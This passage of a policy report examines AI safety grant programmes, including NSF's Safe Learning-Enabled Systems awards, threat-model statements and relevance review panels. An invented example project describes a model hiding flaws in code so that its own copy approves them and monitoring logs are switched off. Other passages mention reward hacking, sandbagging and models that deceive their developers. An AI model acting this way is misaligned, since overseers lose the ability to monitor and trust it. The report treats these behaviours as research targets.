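Six of the 11 projects study vehicles and robots, and two study generative models. Some of these classifications rely on sources other than NSF's summaries. The summary of the offline design project mentions no robot, but Mallon reports that Matni and Pappas plan to test their methods on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue scenario. The summary of the Nebraska project refers only to autonomous systems, but the fuller abstract in Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*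 lists collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians as the hazards.

The second round is harder to reconstruct. In February 2025 the University of Pennsylvania hosted a workshop that was also the programme's annual meeting, and ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks by grant holders. Twelve appear to come from first-round teams. The other nine each concern a different project, matching the number of awards NSF had planned for the programme's second year. Any team that gave no talk would be missing from this count.

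| Second-round project | Lead institution | System studied |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and repairing autonomous vehicles | Purdue | Vehicles and robots |
| Model-based and model-free learning | Cornell, Georgia Tech | Vehicles and robots |
| Robot-assisted ageing in place | New Hampshire | Vehicles and robots |
| No Bad Surprises | Oregon State | Vehicles and robots |
| Safe multi-agent systems | Southern California | Vehicles and robots |
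| Safe foundation models | Illinois | Generative models |
| NetSafe, safe graph neural networks | Illinois | Other machine learning |
| Safe reward and policy learning | Utah | Other machine learning |
| Long-term safety of the human-AI ecosystem | Ohio State | Other machine learning |

Award abstracts and university records confirm that six of these nine projects date from 2024. The other three (the multi-agent, No Bad Surprises and human-AI ecosystem projects) are in the table because they match no first-round award.

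Some of the vehicle projects are very specific. According to the CPS-VO abstract for *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, the Purdue team will search for traffic scenarios that lead to collisions, then find and repair the faulty part of the driving software. In *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) plan to test their methods with robotic cars in a scale model of a city.

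Across the two rounds, 11 of the 20 projects study vehicles and robots, one studies power systems, three study generative models and five study other kinds of machine learning. The largest second-round award with a published amount, $1,499,417, went to a project on robots that help older people at home, according to the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*. The project on large language models received $800,000.

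The grant holders' backgrounds fit this pattern. *Science of Safe AI*, the workshop's report, says that most came from control theory, formal methods (using mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification) or cyber-physical systems, in which computers run physical machinery. The demanding Safety Plan may have attracted researchers from these fields, but they may also have been the most used to applying to the NSF divisions that ran the programme. The list of winners doesn't show whether alignment researchers applied and lost or never applied. Nonprofit research organisations were eligible, but every first-round award went to a university or its research institute.

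The workshop's organisers wanted to broaden the programme, so they also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language. They devoted one of the four discussion groups to attacks and defences, which NSF had excluded from the call. They also described improving "factuality and logical reasoning" in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as critical to safety. Developers want those improvements for commercial reasons, so a project on them might have broken the rule on downstream effects. Broadening the programme this way would have brought in more work on language models, but not necessarily more on models that pursue the wrong goals.

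### Whether this was drift

A critic could argue that the programme drifted because NSF took money meant for the risks of advanced AI and spent most of it on research on cars and robots, which does little to reduce those risks. Each step of this argument needs checking.

Open Philanthropy provided only a quarter of the money, and NSF provided the rest for the purpose stated in the call. Open Philanthropy listed its grant under risks from advanced AI but said it would support work on the safety of "machine learning systems". That description also covers a proof that a learned controller will not crash a drone.

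The critic is right that most of the projects (12 of the 20) concern physical systems. But these projects fit the call's text, in which NSF named autonomous and cyber-physical systems among the systems it had in mind and robustness among its notions of safety. The only objection based on the text is that NSF asked for general methods that "go beyond specific problem instances" and apply to state-of-the-art learning systems. A tool for repairing driving software might not meet that requirement, although its developers could reply that driving software is itself a state-of-the-art learning system.

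It is less clear whether such work does little about advanced AI, because the system a team studies is only a rough guide to the problem it addresses. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems*, Lindemann (2025) works on teams of machines for jobs such as preventing wildfires, but he also asks how to avoid reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Alignment researchers study the same problem in language models. Brown (2025) presents *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* as work on "the alignment problem". He wants to calculate how badly a system might perform when it has learned its goals from human feedback, and to design short tests of whether it has learned the right ones. Developers also use human feedback to train chatbots, so his methods might carry over.

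Work on language models does not always closely address the co-funder's concern. In *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, Adams (2024) reports that the Illinois team will measure false and inconsistent answers. The team uses "alignment safety" to mean matching a model's responses to users' objectives, particularly by avoiding false or misleading information. That would help a patient who asks a chatbot about symptoms, but a model that deceived its developers in the same way every time could score well on consistency.

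The published amounts allow a rough check on whether funding for work on the co-funder's problem matched its contribution. If both first-round projects on generative models received the $1.5 million maximum, they account for $3 million. The Illinois language model project adds $0.8 million, and Brown's award, listed in his CV as $439,425, brings the total to about $4.2 million. Even if all four projects count as work on advanced AI, that is less than the $5 million that Open Philanthropy gave. Counting No Bad Surprises, a project on aligning robots with human norms, could take the total past $5 million. The result therefore depends on whether an assessor counts one or two doubtful projects.

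Finally, the critic argues that the programme moved away from its purpose. *Science of Safe AI* describes the need for safety in robotics and control systems as the "catalyst" for the programme, which would mean the awards went where NSF had intended from the start. The workshop's organiser and participants wrote this account two years after the call, and most grant holders worked in related fields, so it may reflect what the programme became. But the call supports the account at least in part, because NSF named those systems in it before receiving any proposals.

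The programme did not drift from its call, but much of its work probably did not address Open Philanthropy's concern with advanced AI. That mismatch arose when the partners agreed on the call's text. Open Philanthropy may have accepted it knowingly. Its $5 million helped to create a $20 million programme at a major public funder, and NSF's stated aims included building a community of researchers on safe learning-enabled systems. A philanthropist who thought the field badly needed academics might consider that worthwhile even if most of the first grants went to roboticists.

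### What compulsory sections can enforce

NSF's rules could make applicants define safety, state their assumptions and plan a test. Reviewers could then reject proposals that did these things badly or offered only better accuracy. This improves on a call that only invites work on "safe AI", but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many off-target proposals the rules kept out.

The rules could not make reviewers favour a purpose that was missing from the call. A reviewer comparing a precise Safety Plan for a walking robot with a vague one for a deceptive model had good reason to score the robot proposal higher. Enforcing the same sections more strictly would have widened that gap, because the least understood risks are the hardest to specify. NSF could have corrected for this by asking how each project bears on systems more capable than today's, or by requiring a threat model.

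The partners could also have reserved Open Philanthropy's money for a separate track on advanced AI within the same call. $5 million would have paid for six Foundation projects at $800,000 each. NSF would still have chosen the winners, but its reviewers would have compared those proposals with each other instead of with plans for safer cars. Such a track might have drawn few strong applicants in 2023, so the partners would have needed to let NSF carry unspent money into the second round.

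## Required threat-model statements

NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme required applicants to describe how their own system would stay safe, but not to explain what their work would do about the more advanced systems that worried Open Philanthropy. A funder can ask for that explanation by requiring a threat-model statement, in which the applicant names a system and a harm, describes how the system would cause the harm, and explains how the project's result would reduce it.

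A compulsory safety plan is narrower than a threat-model statement. A team building a warehouse robot can specify that the robot will never touch a wall, and prove it, without mentioning any other machine. A threat-model statement usually concerns a system the team does not have, such as a language model more capable than today's, so the team must argue that its findings will carry over. Requiring only a general account of social benefit is too weak, because an applicant can write that reliable AI will help doctors without identifying anything that could go wrong.

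### One project, two statements

Suppose a university team wants to study how well language models review each other's code. A weak statement for this invented project might read:

> AI agents write more and more of the software that society depends on, and errors in that software could be catastrophic. Our project will contribute to the safe development of advanced AI by making AI-written code more trustworthy.

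A reviewer could agree with the whole statement and still know nothing about the project, because the same words would suit a tool for fixing bugs faster. Reviewers can quickly test for this by attaching the statement to a different proposal and checking whether it still reads as true.

The strong version commits the team to more.

| Sentence in the strong version | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|
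| "Some AI companies use copies of one model both to write code and to review it." | Whether companies work this way |
| "A model with aims of its own could hide a flaw in the code and count on its copy to approve it." | Whether the reviewing copy has that much say, but not whether a future model would have such aims |
| "The flaw could switch off the logs that staff use to monitor the model, so they would not notice it misusing the company's servers." | Whether a code change could switch off the logs |
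| "We will instruct models to hide 500 flaws, then compare how many a copy misses with how many a different model misses." | Whether the experiment tests the route and, at the end, the two numbers |
| "If copies miss more, companies can reduce the risk by giving the review to a different model." | Whether a suitable second model exists, and what it would cost |
| "A model that hides flaws on instruction may do it differently from one with its own reasons." | Whether the team has a plan for dealing with this gap |

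Nobody can check whether a future model would have aims of its own. The funder set the money aside because of the worry that one might, so a reviewer should not reject the proposal for failing to prove it. Reviewers can check the other claims, which also constrain the research. For example, a team that only wanted to build a better bug-finder would have no reason to compare copies of a model with other models.

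### The X-risk sheet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a much longer form, the X-risk sheet. X-risk is short for existential risk, which the paper defines as a risk that can permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. The sheet is meant for researchers analysing their own safety papers, but most of its 15 questions would work in a grant application.

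| No. | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How should the work reduce existential risk from advanced AI? | Written |
| 2 | Which hazards, vulnerabilities or failure modes does it affect directly? | Written |
| 3 | Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Written |
| 4 | In what future scenario could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life, or otherwise do great good? | Written |
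| 5 | Are the findings fragile, for example because they rest on strong theoretical assumptions? | Tick |
| 6 | Is it implausible that a practical system could ever do the task much better than people? | Tick |
| 7 | Does the approach depend strongly on expert supervision or human reliability? | Tick |
| 8 | Does it come at a high cost in general capabilities or economic usefulness? | Tick |
| 9 | How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | Written |
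| 10 | How might it speed up general capabilities or the onset of existential risks? | Written |
| 11 | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? | Tick |
| 12 | Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency? | Tick |
| 13 | Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict skill at the task? | Tick |
| 14 | Does it improve safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities? | Tick |
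| 15 | What else needs clarifying? | Written |

Ticking a box generally counts against the work, though Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer settles whether the work is relevant. The first four questions cover roughly the same material as a threat-model statement. Questions 9 to 14 would help a funder spot projects that improve safety mainly by making models more capable in general, a type of project NSF tried to exclude.

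Applicants have little reason to answer question 10 candidly, but one of the worked examples contains a candid answer. It concerns Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for measuring whether AI agents behave morally. The completed sheet discloses that the team sped up a widely used software library to run its experiments, a speedup that also helps people who build more capable models.

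Hendrycks and Mazeika also break risk into parts:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. In this scheme, alignment research makes the AI system itself less hazardous, monitoring reduces people's exposure to the hazard, and robustness reduces their vulnerability to it. In the code review project, switching to a different reviewer would leave the first model just as hazardous but make the company less vulnerable to it. Asking applicants which of the three their result would change is a quick way to find out how they expect to reduce the harm.

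Another worked example is less reassuring for funders. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in a sheet for another team's paper on adversarial training, which means training an image classifier on pictures altered slightly to fool it. They argue that a powerful AI pursuing a flawed objective would exploit the flaws much as an attacker exploits a classifier's weaknesses, so similar training might one day make objectives harder to exploit. But they concede that the paper's measure of small changes to an image may not be relevant to objectives.

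The argument is reasonable, but Hendrycks and Mazeika made it years after the paper appeared, so it can't have influenced the research. A funder who received the same argument with a proposal could not tell from the text alone whether it had shaped the project or someone had added it just before the deadline.

### What funders ask for

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ties eligibility for its fellowships to existential safety. Such a rule defines which harms count. It excludes a proof that a warehouse robot is safe unless the applicant can explain how the proof would help prevent a catastrophe, but the rule works only if someone checks that explanation.

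UK AISI suggested four points that Alignment Project applicants "may wish to include" in their problem statement: the problem, its importance and relevance to the fund's priorities, the proposed solution, and what was new about it. An applicant could cover all four without naming a system or a harm. UK AISI did require relevance, saying that an application had to pass all five of its assessment criteria, including relevance.

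UK AISI had each of the 101 applicants it shortlisted work for three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped refine the proposal. UK AISI says this stage sharpened the applicants' "theory of change", their account of how the project would lead to the intended effect. The sponsors did not sit on the final panel, because UK AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias". This precaution is sensible, since sponsors who have spent weeks improving a proposal are badly placed to judge it.

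A theory of change can still omit the threat that the research is meant to reduce. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* tells applicants to outline "pathways for impact", including how they will share their findings. A team could describe in detail how its paper would reach an AI developer's engineers without saying what harm this would help them prevent. The institute's Challenge Fund, also from 2025, asked for "clear pathways to impact" and for research that would not happen without the grant, according to UK AISI. The second requirement addresses the right problem, because relabelled work would usually have gone ahead anyway, but few applicants will admit they don't need the money.

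These calls almost require a threat-model statement. UK AISI could require one in a future call by making the four suggestions compulsory and adding the missing questions about system, harm and route.

### Statements that nobody had to defend

Nobody has tested whether threat-model statements prevent drift in AI safety funding. The nearest evidence comes from statements about the harm that research might cause. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to add a section on the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of this section, but reviewers could refer papers for ethical review, so a frank account of possible harm was, if anything, riskier for authors than a bland one.

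*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers, which had a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with rates of 25% in theory and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Synonyms for "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times, but Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure because authors can describe a benefit without using any of these words.

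*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) examines how specific the statements were, which word counts can't show. The researchers read 300 statements in random order and sorted their contents by theme. Of these, 64% mentioned who might be affected, sometimes naming only a broad field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when, rarely in more detail than "immediate" or "long run". Some statements repeated the organisers' suggested sentence, that the work had no foreseeable societal consequence. Others included a caveat that would fit almost any paper in their area. For example, one team wrote that any reinforcement learning method (training by reward) might have military uses, and that "Our work is no exception."

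Like the weak statement about code review, these caveats name a harm but don't explain how it could come about. Researchers probably wrote most of the statements when their work was nearly finished and they could change little. In a survey of 50 researchers by Abuhamad and Rheault, which both teams cite, most respondents had spent less than two hours on their statement. Still, 75% of the theory papers at least attempted one, although the organisers had told researchers they could skip it for very theoretical work. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist.

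### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A large AI institute at Stanford University had a similar requirement, withholding each grant until the applicants had completed an Ethics and Society Review. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, which covered six large grants and 35 small ones.

Applicants had to write a page or more on the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They also had to set out principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that followed from those principles. The reviewers added this second part after early applicants named risks and then argued that the risks were unlikely.

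The institute first used merit to choose the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two academics from different fields then read each of those proposals with its statement, rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments. The panel cleared the less worrying projects and asked the teams behind all six large proposals and ten of the small ones to respond. Three of the small ones went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

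One team wanted to measure stress at work with sensors. It recognised that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked which design features would protect people. The team first explained how it would protect its own research data, but not what might happen once a company sold the technology. After further discussion, it made a modest commitment that, unlike its original promise, others can check. It agreed to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

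The panel raised issues that the applicants had missed on 26 of the 35 small projects. Researchers from 23 of those projects answered a survey, and 58% of respondents said the process had influenced the design of their research. In interviews, though, only four of 16 grant holders could name a concrete change. Two of the four described significant changes, including a new guiding research question. Six other grant holders expected the review to shape their projects later. One engineer said the last of their team's several exchanges with the panel felt like "busy work".

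### Whether the money or the conversation helped

The Stanford applicants seem to have taken their statements more seriously than most NeurIPS authors did. The money at stake and the discussion with the panel may be the reason, but the two exercises also differed in other ways that could explain it.

| | NeurIPS, 2020 | Stanford, first year |
|---|---|---|
| When researchers wrote the statement | Probably near the end of the research | When applying for money |
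| What depended on it | Very little | Release of the grant |
| Who responded to it | Usually nobody | At least two academics |
| What the studies measured | The text of the statements | Mainly what researchers said about the process |
| Main result | 169 words on average, 10% opted out | 58% of survey respondents reported an influence on design |

Timing alone might explain much of the contrast, since a team can redesign a proposal but not a finished experiment. The studies also measured different outcomes. Nobody followed up with the NeurIPS authors to see whether writing a statement had changed their next project. At Stanford, some applicants said they had chosen the programme because of the review, and Bernstein and colleagues had no record of how researchers thought about ethics beforehand.

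The Stanford figures don't separate the effect of money from that of conversation either. Among respondents whom the panel had asked to reply, 67% reported an influence on their design, compared with 58% of all respondents. The gap is small, given that those teams received much more attention and their projects probably had more to fix. Knowing that someone would read the statement may have been enough to influence some teams. One engineer recalled the team deciding to spend two hours thinking up bad uses for its technology, because "We don't want to be embarrassed".

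NeurIPS authors and Stanford applicants were tempted to play down the harm they described because their own research might cause it, whereas alignment applicants are tempted to exaggerate the harm that their research might prevent. Stanford's panel was good at noticing omissions, but a panel reading threat-model statements would mostly need to notice routes to harm that fit the proposed research too conveniently.

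UK AISI could get closer to an answer by using records it should already hold. These are the 500-word problem statements that the 101 shortlisted applicants wrote alone and the full proposals they wrote after working with a sponsor. Outside experts could compare the two and record whether the planned experiments changed or only their descriptions. This would not show what the applicants would have done with an extra month and no sponsor. To find that out, UK AISI would have to give sponsors to a random half of a future shortlist, and the other half might reasonably resent it.

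### Boilerplate

The NeurIPS and Stanford statements predate ChatGPT. Anyone can now give a chatbot the abstract of a project on recognising images in fog and get back a statement that names a system, a harm and a plausible way the system could cause it. That statement will probably read better than the weak one about code review, so reviewers can't treat detail as evidence that the applicant has thought about the problem.

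Reviewers can check whether the threat model affects the work plan. For example, if a code review project's threat model calls for a comparison with a second model, the team has to budget for that model and the comparison. If an applicant has added a threat model to work that was already planned, the experiments will usually be the same as they would have been without it.

A short interview would also help. Reviewers could ask applicants what result would persuade them that they had the route wrong. Applicants who used a language model to tidy up their own argument should be able to answer, but those who asked it to invent the argument may struggle. Interviews would be practical for 101 applicants, though not for more than 800.

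### Applicants who don't know the vocabulary

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask about direct effects and list possible answers, including "treacherous turns", "intrasystem goals" and "proxy misspecification". A cryptographer with a good idea for catching a deceptive model may never have seen these terms. If reviewers reward the vocabulary, the statement will favour people who already work in alignment, which would defeat the purpose of a call meant to bring in others.

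Although the Stanford researchers were writing about their own projects, several wanted examples or more specific questions. One worried that too much help would make the statements "template-y". In the Alignment Project, newcomers got a sponsor only if they passed the first round, and about seven in eight applicants did not pass it.

A funder could reduce this disadvantage by publishing several threat models in plain language. Applicants would choose one and explain only what their result would change about it. Copying would matter less because the funder would have written the threat models, and reviewers could concentrate on the explanation, which only the applicant can supply. The funder should also accept applicants' own threat models, or the call will exclude work on risks that the funder overlooked.

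### Research whose use nobody can name yet

Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves call it "simplistic" to require that all work demonstrate that it reduces risk directly. They argue that accidents in complex systems often have many interacting causes, so insisting on a direct link to one failure excludes work on the conditions that make failures more likely. For example, making a safety feature cheaper does not fix any particular failure, but it may lead more developers to adopt the feature. The X-risk sheet therefore includes a separate question about indirect effects.

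That question also makes it easy for off-target work to qualify. The completed sheets for adversarial training and Jiminy Cricket list "safety culture" among the factors they affect, and almost anyone who publishes a paper with "safety" in the title could say the same. A funder should therefore expect applicants to be as precise about indirect routes as about direct ones. An applicant proposing the cheaper safety feature, for example, could say which developers leave it out today, what including it would cost them and how far the project would cut that cost.

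Some theorists can describe only a conditional use for their work. For example, a mathematician studying how neural networks learn might not be able to name a harm that a theorem would prevent, but could name a safety method that depends on an assumption the theorem would confirm or refute. Reviewers can check whether the method depends on that assumption.

Other applicants will not be able to offer even that, and some of their work may turn out to matter more than any project with a clear threat model. A funder who wants to support such work could exempt a fixed share of the budget, perhaps 10%, from the requirement. Loosening the definition of a threat model to admit these projects would be worse, because every other applicant could then use the looser definition. With a fixed share, the funder knows how much it spends on research with no stated route to reducing harm, and an assessor can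 report that money separately from the on-target share.

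## Specialist review panels and separate relevance tests

A funder has to choose who judges whether each project would help address the threat in the applicant's threat model, and how much that judgement counts. The judges could be academics from across computer science, alignment specialists, the funder's own staff or people who would use the results. They can give relevance a score that the funder averages with the quality scores, or they can apply a relevance test that a proposal must pass however good it is otherwise.

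### Averaging relevance with quality

Suppose a funder wants research on models that deceive their developers, and its reviewers score each proposal out of 10 on five criteria. A highly regarded computer vision group proposes a better way to recognise images in fog. A less experienced team proposes tests for sandbagging. The scores in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Image recognition in fog | Tests for sandbagging |
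|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 | 9 |
| Feasibility | 9 | 7 |
| Innovation | 10 | 7 |
| Usable results | 9 | 7 |
| Team | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 8.0 | 7.4 |

If the funder ranks proposals by average score, the fog project wins. If it first requires a relevance score of at least 6, the fog project is excluded, and the sandbagging team competes only with other teams working on the funder's problem.

The average fails here because relevance makes up only a fifth of it. An applicant can lose four points on relevance and make up for them by gaining one point on each of the other criteria. Even with a relevance score of zero, the fog project would average 7.6 and still win.

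The funder could give relevance more weight. If w is the weight on relevance, then:

overall score = w × relevance + (1 − w) × average of the other four scores

The sandbagging project scores higher once w exceeds about 26%. At 30%, it scores 7.6 and the fog project scores 7.25. But a fog project with perfect scores on the other four criteria would also score 7.6. A heavier weight makes poor relevance harder to offset, but only a minimum relevance score prevents other criteria from offsetting it.

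Averaging does have the advantage of treating relevance as a matter of degree. Under a separate test with a pass mark of 6, a proposal that one reviewer scores at 5 and another at 6 passes or fails depending on which of them reads it. A funder can deal with this by sending borderline cases to a second reader.

A pass mark also does little good if the same people score everything at once, because a reviewer who admires the fog project and knows the pass mark can give it a 6. The funder can make this harder by collecting the relevance judgements before anyone scores quality, or by giving the two jobs to different people.

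### Why a good panel still passes off-target work

Even careful specialists make mistakes, and the effect of those mistakes depends on how many of the applications are on target. Suppose a call draws 100 applications, of which 20 are on target. The panel passes 90% of the on-target applications and 20% of the rest, so it passes 18 that are on target and 16 that are not. It has judged 82 of the 100 applications correctly, but only 53% of those it passed are on target. If the funder gives all 34 grants of equal size, only 53% of the programme's money goes to on-target work.

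| Situation | On-target applications | On-target passes | Off-target passes | Share of passes on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original call and panel | 20 of 100 | 18 | 16 | 53% |
| Same panel, better-aimed call | 50 of 100 | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Original call, half as many false passes | 20 of 100 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Original call, no on-target work missed | 20 of 100 | 20 | 16 | 56% |

In general, if p is the fraction of applications that are on target, s is the fraction of those that the panel passes, and f is the fraction of off-target applications that it wrongly passes, then:

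share of passes on target = ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

To reach 82% with the original applications, the panel would have to cut its false-pass rate from 20% to 5%, which would be hard for people reading short descriptions of unfamiliar research. Getting more on-target researchers to apply may be easier, which is a reason to name specific problems in the call even when a strong panel will review the applications. Publicity can also attract off-target applicants. If a large prize fund brings in 400 more applicants from general machine learning, the same panel will pass about 80 more off-target proposals.

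Adding a second relevance panel would help if the two panels made unrelated mistakes. Two panels with the error rates above would together pass 81% of on-target applications and 4% of the others. From the original call, about 16 on-target proposals and three off-target ones would pass, so 84% of those that passed would be on target. However, the funder would lose four on-target proposals instead of two. The benefit would also shrink if both panels believed the same well-written but misleading threat model, which could easily happen.

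Most funders can't pay for every proposal that passes. If this one can fund only ten and picks the ten best-written of the 34, the result could be worse than 53%, because off-target applicants may come from larger fields with more practice at writing proposals.

### Two tiers in the military medical programmes

The Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs, which manage money Congress adds to the US defence budget for particular diseases, split the review of proposals between a panel that judges scientific merit and a programmatic panel that judges fit with the programme's goals. The Institute of Medicine recommended a two-tier system in 1993, and the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs Review Process* (2016) describes how it worked in practice. In 2014 the programmes used 3,195 merit reviewers and 309 programmatic reviewers.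 Both tiers include scientists and "consumers", who represent the views of people affected by the disease.

Each year, the programmatic panel starts by identifying gaps in research on the disease and deciding what kinds of award to offer. In most programmes it then screens short pre-applications and invites some of the applicants to submit full ones. This screening raises the proportion of proposals reaching the merit panel that are relevant.

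After the merit panel scores the full applications, the programmatic panel meets again. Two members read each assigned application beforehand and lead the discussion. Staff remind the panel that the meeting is not a second review of scientific merit. Members vote yes, no or "maybe" on funding each application, and keep discussing it until there is a majority. The chair then invites them to champion any application that scored lower on merit but might serve the programme for another reason. For some awards, the highest-rated applicants also present their work in person and answer the panel's questions.

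Despite the reminder, the programmatic panel judges more than relevance. Its members consider merit scores, innovation, relevance and the balance of the whole portfolio together, without scoring each one. The National Academies could not establish how much weight the merit scores carried. For prostate cancer awards, one question was whether the proposed sample was large enough to show statistical significance, which is a matter of scientific quality. A very strong proposal with a weak connection to the programme's goals could therefore still pass, although the panel is free to reject it.

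The programmes' merit panels used a scale for the individual criteria that ran in the opposite direction from the scale for the overall score, to stop reviewers from simply averaging the criterion scores. Several reviewers found this confusing, and the National Academies recommended updating the scoring system.

The 2016 evaluation found the review process generally effective and not in need of extensive changes. The main complaint about the second tier was secrecy. Several merit reviewers felt that the programmatic panel had ignored them, because it funded applications they had scored lower. A working relevance judgement should sometimes have that result, but so would favouritism, and outsiders had little information to tell them apart. Some unsuccessful applicants received a short explanation of the decision, at the programme manager's discretion. The National Academies recommended giving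 every applicant a summary of the programmatic review and telling merit reviewers which applications the panel had recommended.

The favourable verdict covers only the process. Congress had not asked the committee to assess the research, and the two contractors that recruit and train the reviewers gave the committee almost no information. The committee also knew of no concerted outside effort to find out whether the funded research had helped the programmes achieve their missions. The evaluation is therefore good evidence that a funder can run two-tier review on more than $1 billion a year, but it does not show that the second tier increased the share of funded research that was on target. An alignment panel would also have a harder job, because relevance to alignment is much harder to judge than relevance to breast cancer.

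### The relevance step in the EPA's STAR grants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) separated the relevance test more clearly in its Science to Achieve Results (STAR) programme, which had about $39 million for outside research in 2016. The National Academies' *A Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Science to Achieve Results* (2017) compared STAR with six other American research programmes. Only STAR reviewed relevance separately from the rest of its programmatic review. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, considered relevance together with the applicant's past performance, and the Department of Agriculture's research institute relied on peer review alone.

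In the EPA's STAR programme, outside scientists first scored each proposal for merit. Under a procedure that the EPA completed in December 2016, high-scoring proposals then went to a panel of EPA staff only, who had four weeks to judge each proposal's relevance. These reviewers needed expertise in the science and came from the agency's regional and programme offices as well as its research office. At least three of them read each application and scored it against criteria published in the call.

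The programme offices had complained of being left out. *Environmental Research*, a 2000 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that some grants were more useful to those offices than others. The research office had not consistently sought the offices' views when reviewing proposals for relevance. Officials said the underlying problem was that STAR's two goals, meeting the offices' needs and advancing environmental science generally, could conflict.

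Giving the offices seats on the panel helps with the first goal but may hurt the second. Under US law, grants are supposed to benefit the nation rather than the agency that awards them. Staff who need an answer for next year's regulation may undervalue research that will matter in ten years. An AI safety institute that uses its own staff as reviewers could similarly favor research on the models it is testing now. It could reduce this bias by writing down the reference purpose and having staff judge proposals against that rather than against their own workload.

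The order of the two steps also matters. STAR's relevance reviewers saw only proposals with high merit scores, so they could reject irrelevant ones but had no chance to rescue a relevant proposal with a lower score. If a funder used the same order for the two invented proposals, with a quality cut-off of 8, it would support neither. The fog project, averaging 9.5 on the other four criteria, would reach the relevance panel and be rejected there. The sandbagging project, averaging 7, would never reach that panel. The military programmes avoid this problem by screening pre-applications for fit and letting panel members champion lower-scored applications. A funder could also test for relevance first and then rank the proposals that pass by quality.

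The EPA finished the new procedure after the National Academies committee's last meeting, so the committee could describe the procedure but not judge its results.

### How the Alignment Project chose its grants

UK AISI put relevance first among the Alignment Project's five assessment criteria, ahead of feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. An application had to pass all five, so relevance was formally a separate test, and even a brilliant project should have failed if it wasn't relevant to alignment. But when an applicant asked which criteria counted most at the first stage, UK AISI replied that it evaluated applications "holistically", and it gave no pass marks in its guidance. A reviewer could reasonably have taken the reply to mean that an exciting idea could make up for a weak connection to alignment.

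The relevance criterion covers more than relevance. In its guidance, UK AISI told applicants that their problem statement should be well defined, which is a matter of quality. It also said that a proposal should explain how it would advance the research priorities, fill gaps in existing knowledge or provide insights for policymakers and practitioners. Because of the "or", a proposal could meet this requirement just by filling a gap in knowledge, as almost any competent research does. Reviewers would have had a clearer test if UK AISI had asked them only whether the project would help to answer its control question or its alignment question.

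The selection had two stages:

| Stage | Who judged | Applications in | Applications passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short application | Research sponsors, after eligibility checks | More than 800 | 101 |
| Full proposal | Expert reviewers and a moderation board, independent of the sponsors | 101 | 60 |

Keeping the sponsors off the final panel protected the second stage, but the sponsors judged the first stage, where they rejected about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications. The independent panel rejected only 41.

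This arrangement has merit because sponsors know the research agenda well and had not yet worked with any applicants on their proposals when they chose the shortlist. But they probably had to read quickly, because the AI Security Institute planned to tell applicants the outcome on 17 September, a week after the deadline. The institute may have taken longer, since it announced the awards about three months later than planned. Spending ten minutes on each of 800 applications would take experts 133 hours, and ten minutes is not long to decide whether a cryptographer's unfamiliar idea is relevant to alignment.

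The final panel checked relevance a second time, but its mistakes were probably not independent of the sponsors'. It saw only proposals that sponsors had already found relevant and had spent weeks helping applicants argue for. The panel was right to be impressed if a sponsor had helped a team redesign its experiments around a real alignment problem. But if the sponsor had mainly improved the explanation, the panel was less likely to spot a weak project than it would have been before that help.

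UK AISI also said that unsuccessful applicants would not get individual feedback. That is understandable with more than 700 of them, but a researcher from another field would not learn whether the idea was irrelevant to the call or just badly explained. Ticking a box to show which criterion an application failed would take the funder very little effort. It would also leave a record of how often applications were rejected for relevance rather than quality.

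### Expert reviewers who favour their own area

Specialists should be better at spotting a relabelled project, but they may also prefer work that resembles their own. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias.

Her model of the problem is simple. Write U for the value of the best alternative use of the money, and B for the personal benefit a reviewer gets when their own area receives a grant. The reviewer recommends:

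- an application in another area if its expected quality is above U
- an application in their own area if its expected quality is above U − B

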